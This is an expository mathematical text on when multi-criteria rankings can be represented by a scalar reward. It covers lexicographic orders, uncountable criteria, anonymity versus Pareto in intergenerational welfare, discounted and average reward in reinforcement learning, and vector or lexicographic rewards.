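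We now have a separate interval for every real number t from 0 to 1. As in the lexicographic proof, this is impossible, because each interval would need its own rational number.

For any other uncountable K, Zermelo's theorem guarantees that we can put the criteria in some order and define xₜ and yₜ in the same way. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's claim that xₛ is strictly better than yₜ whenever t comes before s needs a small correction, because the two are the same option if s comes immediately after t. The proof still works because it only needs U(yₜ) ≤ U(xₛ), and two open intervals that meet at an endpoint do not overlap.

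### Why the proof resembles the lexicographic one

The speed-limit rides have the same order as the taxis ranked by safety and then by child seat, with xₜ corresponding to the pair (t, 0) and yₜ to (t, 1). For each t, (t, 1) ranks just above (t, 0), and both rank below every pair with a larger first number. This is the lexicographic order on a real number and a yes-or-no answer, which no real-valued function can represent.

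With only two criteria, a strictly monotone score was possible despite this lexicographic order, because Pareto comparison left (r, 1) and (s, 0) incomparable and a score could put them in either order. Here the Pareto order ranks every pair of rides in the chain. Every strictly monotone ranking must therefore contain the whole lexicographic order, so no real-valued score can represent such a ranking.

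No real-valued score works here because each moment from 0 to 1 requires its own jump in the score, and the real line has room for only countably many separate jumps. The number of options alone doesn't explain the failure. There are more yes-or-no options on these moments than there are real numbers, but a score could give many of them the same value. The proof uses only two options for each moment, which is exactly as many options as there are real numbers.

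The theorem also applies if only some of the criteria can vary freely, as long as there are uncountably many that can. We can hold the other scores fixed and use the same proof.

### Strictly monotone rankings exist but are not continuous

Strictly monotone rankings exist for any set of options and any K (Theorem 2). Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro prove this with their lexicographic ranking on a well-order of the criteria. Without such rankings, Theorem 1 would have little content, because there would be nothing to represent.

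This ranking is transitive. Suppose x ranks above y because of a difference on criterion j, and y ranks above z because of a difference on criterion k. Let m be whichever of j and k comes first. On every criterion before m, all three options have the same score. On m, x scores at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. So x ranks above z.

When every combination of scores is possible, the ranking isn't continuous, for the same reason that ranking taxis by safety and then timeliness isn't.

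Theorem 3 shows that every other strictly monotone ranking is also discontinuous when K is uncountable and every combination of scores from 0 to 1 is possible. This holds for any notion of closeness under which adding options together and multiplying them by numbers are continuous operations. If such a ranking were continuous, it would be continuous on the set of options whose scores all lie between 0 and 1. The best option in this set scores 1 on everything, and the worst scores 0 on everything. The set is path-connected because we can move continuously from any option to any other by blending their scores in changing proportions. By Monteiro's theorem, a continuous ranking of a path-connected space with a best and a worst option has a representation, but by Theorem 1 this ranking has none, so it can't be continuous.

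As written, Theorem 3 states that every continuous ranking of these options has a representation, even if the ranking isn't strictly monotone. This is too broad, because the proof requires a best and a worst option. With distance defined as the largest difference on any criterion, these options form a non-separable metric space. Every non-separable metric space has a continuous ranking without a representation, a result that Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro credit to Estévez and Hervés-Beloso (1995). The theorem still holds for strictly monotone rankings, since they always have a best and a worst option.

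A scalar reward can be continuous and still rise with every Pareto improvement when the list of criteria is countable. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, and no score changes by more than 0.01, the weighted sum changes by at most 0.01.

### Options that score on only a few criteria

Theorem 1 requires options that can have non-zero scores on uncountably many criteria at once. If each option has a non-zero score on only finitely many criteria, the unweighted sum of its scores is finite and rises with every strict improvement. This holds for any K, even if the scores are unbounded.

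The plain sum also works in the example that Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro contrast with their theorem, where no score is negative and each option's scores have a finite total. An option can have positive scores on infinitely many criteria, such as 1/2 on one, 1/4 on a second, 1/8 on a third and so on, for a total of 1.

The detection lemma doesn't cover this case. Any countable list of criteria leaves out some criterion k, so an option that scores 1 on k alone matches one that scores 0 on everything on every listed criterion, even though their totals differ. This fits Hack and colleagues' more general condition, which requires countably many increasing sets that separate every strict improvement. Those sets can depend on many criteria at once, as "total score above q" does. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient for a strictly monotone score, but not necessary.

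The plain sum works in Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's example because every option's total is finite. They explain the contrast by noting that each option has only countably many non-zero scores, but that alone does not guarantee that a strictly monotone score exists. A counterexample uses an uncountable well-ordered set of criteria, in which each criterion has only countably many before it, and allows every yes-or-no option that scores 1 on countably many criteria. Each xₜ and yₜ from the proof of Theorem 1 is such an option, so the proof still works and no strictly monotone score exists. In this case, the total is infinite for any option that scores 1 on infinitely many criteria.

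*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) uses a similar uncountable chain to build an example with options that can be mixed in any proportion. A family of functions that respect mixing defines the partial order, but no real-valued function strictly increases with it. Such a family therefore does not guarantee a single strictly monotone score.

### Ignoring negligible differences

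In the speed-limit example, xₜ and yₜ differ at only one moment, so most people would see no practical difference between them. We can build this into the comparison by treating two rides as the same if they differ only on a negligible set of moments, meaning a set that fits inside intervals whose total length is as small as we like.

A ride then counts as a strict improvement if it is at least as good outside a negligible set and better on a set that isn't negligible. Every such improvement raises the integral of the score over the hour, which here is the length of time within the speed limit. This is because if one ride is at least as good as another outside a negligible set and their integrals are equal, the rides can differ only on a negligible set. Both xₜ and yₜ now score t. A ride within the limit for 0.31 hours scores higher than one within it for only the first 0.3 hours of that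 period.

Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro note that their impossibility result doesn't apply to integrable functions treated in this way. They state this for any σ-finite measure, which assigns sizes to sets of criteria so that K splits into countably many parts of finite size. The proof of Theorem 1 fails because xₜ and yₜ now count as the same option.

This escape weakens the original requirement, because a gain no longer counts if it occurs only on a negligible set of moments. Every countable set is negligible, including a single moment or all the rational moments, and so are some uncountable sets. If one moment matters, such as when the taxi passes a school at t = 0.5, the designer can add the score at that moment to the integral. The same method can protect countably many moments, using weights with a finite total. By Theorem 1, no single score can protect every moment if all the yes-or-no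 rides are possible.

### A finite list that grows without limit

A rubric that gains a few criteria at each update has only countably many, even if the updates go on forever, because we can list the criteria in the order they arrive. The designer can therefore choose a rule for the weights before knowing what the criteria will be. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 1, the nth to arrive can have a weight of 1/2ⁿ. The weighted sum then respects every strict Pareto improvement, both on each finite list and on the whole infinite list.

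With these weights, the criteria after the tenth can together change a score by at most 1/1024. If two answers' scores differ by more than that after ten criteria, the later ones cannot reverse their order. With weights of 1/(n(n + 1)), the criteria after the tenth have a combined weight of 1/11, so they can change the score more.

Each criterion written down separately is a finite text, and there are only countably many finite texts. Theorem 1 therefore never applies to a rubric that states its criteria one by one, however long it grows. A single phrase, such as "for every deadline within the hour", can describe uncountably many criteria. Even then, the theorem applies only if the scores can vary freely enough, and scores for different deadlines can't.

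If each answer only ever has non-zero scores on finitely many criteria, the designer can add up the scores with equal weights. But some rubrics keep gaining criteria that apply to every answer, such as clarity or politeness, and the sum may then grow without limit. Taking the average keeps the score bounded, and the average is strictly monotone for every finite list. However, a gain of 0.4 on one criterion raises the average by 0.04 when there are ten criteria and by only 0.0004 when there are a thousand. This effect tends to zero as the list grows, so the improvement doesn't change the limit of the averages.

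## What if all criteria must count equally?

A weighted sum over infinitely many criteria can respect every strict improvement only if its weights shrink towards zero, so it has to favour some criteria over others. Suppose a taxi service scores 1 for each safe day and 0 for each unsafe one, and day n has weight 1/2ⁿ. A service whose only safe day is the first gets a total of 0.5, while one whose only safe day is the thirtieth gets about 0.000000001.

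Anonymity rules out this favouritism by requiring the overall value to stay the same when two criteria swap scores. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement of finitely many scores, so the two taxi services would have to tie. Equal weights satisfy both anonymity and strict monotonicity when the list of criteria is finite, but no formula satisfies both when the list is infinite and every combination of scores is possible, even if every score is 0 or 1.

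### From generations to a theorem

Economists discovered this while studying generations. If each generation's welfare is a criterion and there is no last generation, the list is infinite, and a weighted sum with shrinking weights counts people for less the later they are born. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when a person lives doesn't affect the value of their happiness. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that a perfectly patient player in an endless game poses the same formal problem, because the player doesn't care about the order of any finite set of payoffs.

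In 1965, the economist Peter Diamond stated equal treatment, or anonymity, as an axiom. He proved that no continuous complete ranking of infinite lists of scores from 0 to 1 satisfies both anonymity and strict Pareto, which requires every strict Pareto improvement to rank higher. Continuity here uses the largest difference on any criterion as the distance between two lists.

A short argument shows the conflict. Let x score 1 on the first criterion, and let its other scores run through all the fractions from 0 to 1. Let y be the same, except that it scores 0 on the first criterion. For any whole number m, pick later criteria on which x scores 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, (m − 1)/m. Now move x's score of 1 from the first criterion to the criterion that had (m − 1)/m, move (m − 1)/m to the criterion that had (m − 2)/m, and so on down to the criterion that had 0, whose 0 moves to the first criterion.

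The rearranged option differs from y by at most 1/m on any criterion and ties with x by anonymity. As m grows, these rearrangements converge to y, so by continuity y is at least as good as x, even though x is a strict improvement on y.

This left open whether a discontinuous formula could work. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra settled that in 2003.

**Theorem (Basu and Mitra).** Suppose the criteria form an infinite list and the options include every way of scoring 0 or 1 on each. Then no real-valued function of the options is both strictly monotone and anonymous.

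To prove it, list the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and match criterion n with qₙ. For every real number r between 0 and 1, define two options:

- x(r) scores 1 on criterion n if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise.
- y(r) is the same as x(r), except that its first 0 becomes a 1.

Suppose W is strictly monotone and anonymous. Then W(x(r)) < W(y(r)), so let I(r) be the open interval between these two numbers. We need to show that if r < s, then W(y(r)) < W(x(s)), so that I(r) lies entirely below I(s).

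The option x(s) scores 1 wherever x(r) does, and also on the infinitely many criteria whose fractions lie between r and s. If the extra 1 in y(r) is on one of those criteria, x(s) is a strict improvement on y(r) and the claim follows. Otherwise x(s) has a 0 where y(r) has its extra 1, and we can swap that 1 with a 0 in y(r) on some criterion whose fraction lies between r and s. By anonymity, the resulting option has the same value as y(r), and x(s) is a strict improvement on it.

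The table shows the second case for r = 0.3 and s = 0.45, with the fractions listed by denominator. The swap is between the criteria for 1/2 and 1/3.

| Option | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
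| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every real number r between 0 and 1 now has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. This is impossible for the same reason as in the lexicographic proof.

Anonymity keeps the intervals from overlapping. Weights of 1/2ⁿ violate anonymity, and under them x(0.3) scores about 0.08, x(0.45) about 0.34 and y(0.3) about 0.58. Compared with x(0.3), y(0.3) gains more on the first criterion than x(0.45) gains in total, so the intervals for 0.3 and 0.45 overlap and there is no contradiction.

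Relaxing anonymity slightly doesn't remove the impossibility. In *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero drop the requirement that an option tie with its own rearrangements. They require only that if x improves on y, x still scores higher after any rearrangement of finitely many scores in either option. This weaker condition is enough for the proof.

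### How much of Pareto has to go

If we insist on anonymity and a real number, some improvements must go unrewarded. Crespo and colleagues argue that this matters little when only one generation gains, because one generation is negligible among infinitely many. They propose infinite Pareto, under which the number is required to rise only when infinitely many criteria improve and none gets worse.

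But no scalar reward can both respect strict Pareto improvement and count all criteria equally, even with yes-or-no scores. To show this, we change 0s in x(r) to 1s on infinitely many criteria whose fractions decrease towards r, instead of changing a single 0. For any s above r, only finitely many of those fractions are s or more, so we can swap the corresponding 1s into places where x(s) has a 1. After the swap, x(s) is still better on infinitely many criteria.

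An infinite set of improved criteria can still be sparse, as when a taxi service improves only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000, .... Several authors have therefore looked at the share of the first n criteria that improve. The lower density of a set of criteria is the lower limit of this share as n grows, and the upper density is its upper limit. The two differ if the share does not converge.

No scalar reward that counts all criteria equally can rise whenever the set of improved criteria has positive upper density, even if each criterion has only two possible scores. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) prove this in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*. They group the criteria into blocks, where block n runs from just after (n − 1)! up to n! and so contains a share of 1 − 1/n of all the criteria up to its end. Improving infinitely many blocks therefore gives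 an upper density of 1, and the Basu–Mitra argument works with blocks in place of single criteria.

Lower density is where a number first becomes possible. Petri (2019) showed that the lower limit of the running average,

W(x) = lim inf (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n))/n,

is anonymous and rises whenever the improved criteria have positive lower density, provided that there are only finitely many possible scores. Finitely many scores have a smallest gap g between them. If the improved criteria have lower density d, the running average eventually rises by almost gd or more, so its lower limit rises by at least gd. A taxi service that turns every tenth day from unsafe to safe raises its average by 0.1.

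With infinitely many possible scores, gains can shrink from one criterion to the next so that the average doesn't rise. Other formulas fail too, even if the reward has to rise only when the improved criteria have density one, meaning that their share tends to 1. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, prove that an anonymous reward, one that counts all criteria equally, can meet this requirement only if the set of possible scores is finite.

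Suppose, as in their proof, that the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day in a sparse set gets a score of 1, and the remaining days get scores of 2, 3, 4, … in order. If we take one day out of the sparse set, it joins the numbered days, and the score of every numbered day after it rises by one. This change improves almost every day, so the scalar reward would have to jump, and there is again one jump for every real number between 0 and 1.

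Weak Pareto requires the reward to rise only when every criterion improves. If the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on, taking the lowest score as the reward is an anonymous formula that satisfies it. In 2011 Dubey and Mitra showed that such a formula exists exactly when the set of possible scores contains no subset ordered like the integers …, −1, 0, 1, …. Equivalently, every non-empty subset of the possible scores must have a lowest or a highest member. Finite sets and the positive whole numbers meet this condition. The fractions between 0 and 1 do not, because they include …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, which has no lowest or highest member.

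Where the condition holds, a weighted average of the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of an option's scores works as the reward, provided we first compress any unbounded scores into a bounded range. The upper bound is needed when the possible scores form a set such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, because the lists 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … and 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … both have a greatest lower bound of 0, but the first has a higher top score.

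As Zame notes, when every score is 0 or 1, weak Pareto requires only that the list of all 1s rank above the list of all 0s.

### Counting scores instead of adding them

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, strengthen weak Pareto to almost weak Pareto, which requires the number to rise if no criterion gets worse and all but finitely many improve. They prove that an anonymous number with this property exists under exactly the same condition as for weak Pareto, namely that no subset of the allowed scores is ordered like the integers.

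Their construction counts how often each score occurs. Suppose the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each option, they list the number of criteria that score 1, then the number that score 2, and so on. If a count is infinite, they replace all later counts with ∞. Between two options, they prefer the one with the smaller count at the first place where the lists differ.

Suppose one option scores 1, 3, 3, 3, … and another scores 1, 2, 2, 2, …. They tie on their lowest score, but their counts are (1, 0, ∞, ∞, …) and (1, ∞, ∞, ∞, …), so the first option wins.

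This comparison is lexicographic, but each entry has only countably many possible values (0, 1, 2, …, ∞) and the entries form an ordinary infinite list, so by Giarlotta's rule the ranking has a real-valued representation. Dubey and Laguzzi build one directly. They list the count sequences that are ∞ from some point on, then score an option by adding 2⁻ⁿ for each n where the option's counts equal or beat the nth sequence in the list.

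To see why the number rises as required, suppose x is at least as good as y on every criterion and better on all but finitely many. Let c be the lowest score of x on the criteria after the last tie. Then x has only finitely many scores below c. Wherever x scores below c, so does y, and y also scores below c on a later criterion where x scores c. So y has more scores below c than x, and the first count on which they differ favours x.

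If the scores can also approach a limit from above, the construction counts the highest scores as well and alternates between the two ends.

The number is also stationary, meaning that removing a shared first score never changes a comparison. The bounds formula for weak Pareto lacks this property. It ranks 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and 1/2, 3/4, 4/5, … equally, but ranks the second list higher once the shared 1/2 is removed.

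The drawback is that many real gains don't change the reward. If an option scores 2 on infinitely many criteria, raising one of those scores to 3 still leaves infinitely many 2s, and the reward stays the same.

The table lists these conditions from strongest to weakest. In every row the criteria form an infinite list, every combination of the allowed scores is possible, and no criterion gets worse.

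| Gains that must raise the number | Sets of scores for which an anonymous number exists | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one criterion | None with two or more scores | None |
| On infinitely many criteria | None with two or more scores | None |
| On a set of positive upper density | None with two or more scores | None |
| On a set of positive lower density | Finite sets | Lower limit of the running average |
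| On a set of density one | Finite sets | Lower limit of the running average |
| On all but finitely many criteria | Sets with no subset ordered like the integers | Counts of each score, compared in order |
| On every criterion | Sets with no subset ordered like the integers | Weighted average of the lower and upper bounds |
| On every criterion, by at least some fixed amount | All sets with a lower bound | Greatest lower bound |

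Dubey and Laguzzi list the condition in the last row as impossible for bounded scores, but that must be a slip, because if every score rises by at least 0.1, so does the greatest lower bound.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

Perhaps a designer could give up the scalar reward and keep a ranking that satisfies anonymity and strict Pareto. Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. His proof starts by ranking x above y if some rearrangement of finitely many of x's scores is a strict improvement on y. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A lemma by Edward Szpilrajn shows that this partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking.

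*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes a second method that makes the difficulty easier to see. The method compares the totals of x and y after the first n criteria, for every n, and ranks x at least as high as y if x's total is at least as high for a "large" set of values of n. The large sets are those in a free ultrafilter, which contains exactly one of every set and its complement, the overlap of any two of its sets, and no finite set.

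If we compare the running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the first list is ahead after every odd n and level after every even n. The first list wins if the set of odd numbers counts as large, and the two tie if the set of even numbers does. We can choose which set counts as large in this case, but no explicit rule settles every case.

Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that no one can explicitly describe such a ranking, even if it only has to satisfy weak Pareto. Zame confirmed this for scores from 0 to 1. The ranking would have to contain a non-measurable set, meaning one to which we can't consistently assign a probability. Proving that such sets exist requires some form of the axiom of choice. So nobody can define a ranking by a formula and prove from the usual axioms of set theory that it has the required properties.

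Zame's argument for yes-or-no scores and strict Pareto goes roughly as follows. All the scores of two options x and y are chosen by tossing fair coins, and the event "x ranks above y" is assumed to have a probability. By anonymity, rearranging finitely many scores doesn't affect this event, so a theorem of probability (the Hewitt–Savage law) implies that its probability is 0 or 1. The event "y ranks above x" has the same probability by symmetry. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, which means that x and y almost surely tie. Reversing y's score on the first criterion gives a new option that is just as random as y, so it almost surely ties with x too. It therefore almost surely ties with y, which violates strict Pareto because one of the two is a strict improvement on the other.

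Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no scores and infinite Pareto, using a non-Ramsey set instead. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. For weak Pareto, Dubey's *Fleurbaey-Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order* (2011) extends the result to every set of scores that contains a copy of the integers.

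Zame's first theorem wrongly implies that a ranking of this kind must treat almost all pairs of options as tied. Greinecker and Nielsen correct this in a paper with the same title as Zame's, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, by constructing a ranking that satisfies anonymity and strict Pareto and leaves almost no ties. They also show that the mistake doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, because those apply the faulty step only to measurable sets, where it is valid.

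Lexicographic order on pairs of real scores has no real-valued representation either, but anyone can apply it by finding the first score that differs. By contrast, for every condition in the table, wherever no anonymous scalar reward can meet the condition, any anonymous ranking that meets it is non-constructive, so a designer couldn't program that ranking.

### Time steps as criteria

In a reinforcement-learning task that never ends, we can treat the reward at each time step as a separate criterion. The usual discounted return respects every strict improvement, but it isn't anonymous. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 in the first reward adds 1 to the return, while the same gain 100 steps later adds 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027.

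Long-run average reward, by contrast, is anonymous but violates strict Pareto. A gain of 1 at a single step adds 1/n to the average of the first n rewards, and 1/n tends to zero as n grows. An agent could waste its first million steps and still have the best possible average.

A third approach is to compare discounted returns as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that any decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal.

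This is because the only policies that matter are those that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of them. Each policy's expected discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such ratios changes sign only finitely many times (or is always zero), so the order of the policies stays fixed beyond some value of γ.

In these problems, we can write a policy's expected return as

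g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1,

where g is the average reward per step and h, called the bias, measures how much the policy gains or loses along the way. Arthur Veinott's sensitive discount criteria, published in 1969, compare policies by g first, then by h, then by the coefficients of the later terms in order. Comparing g alone gives the average criterion, and comparing all the coefficients gives Blackwell optimality.

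The table applies these criteria to four sequences of rewards.

| Rewards | Average g | Bias h | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 1 at every step | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Q: 5 at the first step, then 1 forever | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| R: 1 at every step, except for a 5 that comes 100 steps after the first | 1 | 4 | 10.0001 |
| S: 0 for ten steps, then 2 forever | 2 | −20 | 6.97 |

The average puts S first but ties the other three. Discounting at 0.9 separates all four but puts S last. Comparing g and then h puts S first, then Q and R tied, then P, so the one-off gain in Q and R counts whenever it comes.

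Blackwell's comparison goes further and ranks Q above R, because Q's extra 4 comes sooner and so counts for more at every γ below 1. Zame mistakenly lists this comparison, under the name "patient limit", among those that treat all periods equally. R is only a rearrangement of Q, so a comparison that treated all periods equally would rank them the same.

In a finite problem, ranking the expected rewards of such policies by g, with ties broken by h, is anonymous and strictly monotone. A gain that keeps recurring raises g, while one that fades away leaves g unchanged and raises h. This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra, because their proof relies on uncountably many reward sequences, most of which never settle into a repeating cycle. In a finite deterministic environment, each of these policies eventually repeats a cycle. With yes-or-no rewards, only countably many sequences end in a repeating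 cycle, so a single real number can represent this ranking.

In any finite problem, maximizing an ordinary discounted return also selects a Blackwell-optimal policy if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, but no single γ below 1 is close enough for every problem. S has a higher return than Q once γ is slightly above 0.95, but if S's better rewards came after 1,000 steps instead of ten, γ would have to exceed about 0.9993.

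### When criteria are interchangeable

Anonymity is a reasonable requirement when two criteria differ only in their labels. The standard example is generations, and another is repeated runs of the same safety test. The criteria must also share a scale, because swapping a safety score with a passenger count is meaningless unless one point of safety is worth one passenger.

Criteria such as safety and energy saving usually aren't interchangeable, even if both are scored out of ten. Anonymity would make taxi C, which scores 9 for safety and 6 for energy saving, tie with a taxi that scores 6 for safety and 9 for energy saving. A designer who cares more about safety has good reason to reject that tie. Equal weights can also be unfair when criteria overlap. A rubric with three criteria for politeness and one for accuracy gives politeness three times the weight of accuracy.

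Unequal weights can also arise without favouritism. Suppose a taxi service has a 10% chance of closing for good at the end of each day. It then operates on day n with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. If we count every safe day equally and take the expected total, we get a discounted sum with γ = 0.9. Later days have smaller weights only because the service is less likely to still be operating.

The impossibility also requires infinitely many criteria that are all interchangeable. If the criteria fall into finite groups and anonymity applies only within each group, a weighted sum works. We can give the first group a total weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, and divide each total equally among the group's members. The taxi service can therefore count all days within a year equally, as long as it doesn't have to count all years equally.

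## Do vector or lexicographic rewards restore strict improvement?

If criteria don't have to count equally, a single real number fails only in some cases with uncountably many criteria. One possible remedy is to reward each option with a vector (a list of numbers) and compare the vectors either entry by entry or lexicographically. Entry-by-entry comparison can preserve every strict improvement, but it leaves most pairs of options unranked. Lexicographic comparison ranks every pair, but the vector needs uncountably many entries if there are uncountably many criteria and every combination of yes-or-no scores is possible. These results apply to choice without risk, where the agent knows every option's scores.

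### Comparing vectors entry by entry

A vector reward with one entry per criterion can rank x above y when none of x's entries is lower than y's and at least one is higher. This is Pareto comparison, so it respects every strict improvement for any K and ranks no other pairs.

An agent can use such a vector to rule out dominated options. Any finite menu has at least one undominated option, so the agent never has to choose one that another option strictly improves on. But the vector doesn't determine which undominated option to choose, and there may be many. Suppose a menu has 100 options with random, independent scores. On average, about 5 are undominated with two criteria and about 14 with three. With ten criteria, the average is over 90. This is because one option beats another on all ten with probability 1/1024, so the chance that any of the other 99 options dominates a given option is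 below 10%.

An agent that accepts any swap between incomparable options can also end up with something strictly worse than it started with. Suppose taxi B is a strict improvement on taxi A, but taxi C is safer than B, and A is more punctual than C. The agent may then swap B for C and C for A. It can avoid this by remembering the options it gave up and refusing anything worse than one of them. An agent that never accepts a fall in a strictly monotone score needs no such memory, because A scores lower than B, so at least one of the two swaps would lower the score.

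### Families of utility functions

Economists call a family of functions a multi-utility representation if x ranks at least as high as y exactly when every function in the family gives x at least as high a value as it gives y. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that we can combine the functions into one vector-valued function and compare its values entry by entry. A multi-utility representation is therefore a vector reward.

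The criteria are one such family for Pareto comparison, but there are others. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes multi-utility as unanimity among all admissible utility functions. For Pareto comparison on finitely many criteria, these can be all weighted sums with non-negative weights. If x scores lower than y on some criterion, the sum that puts all its weight on that criterion ranks x below y, so the functions don't all rank x at least as high as y.

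Evren and Ok (2011) show in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that every partial order has a multi-utility representation. One such representation has a function for each option z, equal to 1 for options at least as good as z and 0 for all others. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1. Otherwise, the function for z = y gives y a 1 and x a 0.

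Multi-utility representations therefore exist even where no strictly monotone score does, but in those cases the family of utilities has to be uncountable. If it were countable, we could combine it into a strictly monotone score with the same kind of weighted sum that works for countably many criteria.

Maximising one function from the family can also select a dominated option. If the function is safety, for example, A ties with B. A family avoids this if all its members are strictly monotone, but Alcantud and colleagues prove that such a family exists only where a single strictly monotone score does. They also prove that finitely many continuous, strictly monotone functions can't represent an incomplete ranking on a connected space, such as the set of pairs of real scores from 0 to 1. For example, 2 × safety + timeliness and safety + 2 × timeliness both rise when safety goes from 0.5 to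 0.8 and timeliness falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though this change isn't a Pareto improvement.

Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a strictly monotone score exists, then each option has one that puts it at the top of every menu on which it is undominated. Choosing among undominated options therefore amounts to choosing among scores. To build such a score for taxi C, we can start with a strictly monotone score with values strictly between 0 and 1, then add 1 to the score of every option at least as good as C, including C itself. C then scores above 1, and any option that isn't at least as good as C scores below 1.

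### Why lexicographic rewards respect every strict improvement

Suppose the priority order is safety, timeliness, then energy saving, and taxi B scores 7, 8 and 6. If engineers improve the taxi without lowering any score, the new version always ranks higher. If safety rises, that decides the comparison. If safety stays at 7 and timeliness rises, timeliness decides it. If only energy saving rises, the first two criteria tie and energy saving decides it.

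In lexicographic order, as defined in Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, one vector ranks above another if they differ and every entry on which it is lower comes after some entry on which it is higher. A strict improvement has no lower entries, so it always ranks higher.

The same reasoning applies to Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's ranking, which, for any set K, compares options lexicographically along a well-order of K. Only identical options tie.

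Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that comparing options lexicographically by any well-ordered sequence of complete rankings gives a complete and transitive ranking. The resulting ranking is also strictly monotone if every strict improvement raises an option in at least one ranking in the sequence and lowers it in none. A designer can therefore try to shorten the reward vector by replacing the individual criteria with entries that each summarise many of them.

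In 1960 the economist John Chipman showed that every complete ranking can be represented by a long enough lexicographic vector. According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), he saw utility as inherently a lexicographic vector and thought that requiring a countable order-dense set of options had no intuitive economic appeal.

### When a second entry helps

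If only some combinations of scores are possible, two real numbers may be enough where one isn't. Suppose that in the one-hour taxi ride with a criterion for every moment, the taxi switches between keeping to the speed limit and speeding only finitely many times. These rides include the xₜ and yₜ from the proof of Theorem 1, so they have no strictly monotone score.

They do have a strictly monotone ranking with two real entries. The first entry is the total time within the limit. The second is a sum over the unbroken stretches that make up that time, some of which may be single moments. A stretch adds 1 if it includes both its endpoints, 0 if it includes only one, and −1 if it includes neither. A single moment adds 1.

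| When the taxi is within the limit | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 up to, but not including, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| From 0 to 0.3, except at 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| From 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| From 0 to 0.3, and at 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |

If a strict improvement doesn't change the total time, it adds only finitely many moments within the limit. Each added moment starts a new stretch, fills in a missing endpoint or joins two stretches, and so raises the second entry by 1. Lexicographic comparison therefore respects every strict improvement among these rides. Entry-by-entry comparison couldn't do this even with an infinite list, because the list would yield a strictly monotone score, and no such score exists.

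### Why no countable vector is enough when criteria vary freely

**Theorem (limit on length).** Suppose K is uncountable and the options include every yes-or-no option. If each option has a vector of countably many real entries in a fixed well-order, the lexicographic ranking of options by these vectors is not strictly monotone.

The entries can be any functions of the options. The rides xₜ and yₜ aren't enough to prove this theorem, because a vector with two entries ranks them correctly. The proof needs a chain of improvements ordered like the countable ordinals. This is an uncountable well-order in which every countable set of members has a later member.

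Because K is uncountable, we can pick a different criterion c(α) for each countable ordinal α. Let z(α) be the option that scores 1 on c(β) for every β before α, and 0 on all other criteria. If β comes before α, then z(α) is a strict improvement on z(β), because it scores 1 wherever z(β) does and also on c(β).

Suppose first that a single real entry v never falls along this chain. For each rational number q that v ever exceeds, there is a first option at which it does so. The rational numbers are countable, so some countable ordinal a comes after all these options. If v rose between two options after a, some rational number q would lie between the two values. But v would already have exceeded q before a and, since it never falls, could not be below q after a. Hence v is constant from a onwards.

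Suppose that a vector with two entries rises lexicographically along the whole chain. The first entry can never fall, because it takes priority, so it is constant from some point on. After that point, only the second entry can differ between options, so it can't fall either and eventually becomes constant too. From then on, every option has the same vector, which contradicts the assumption that the vector rises with each strict improvement.

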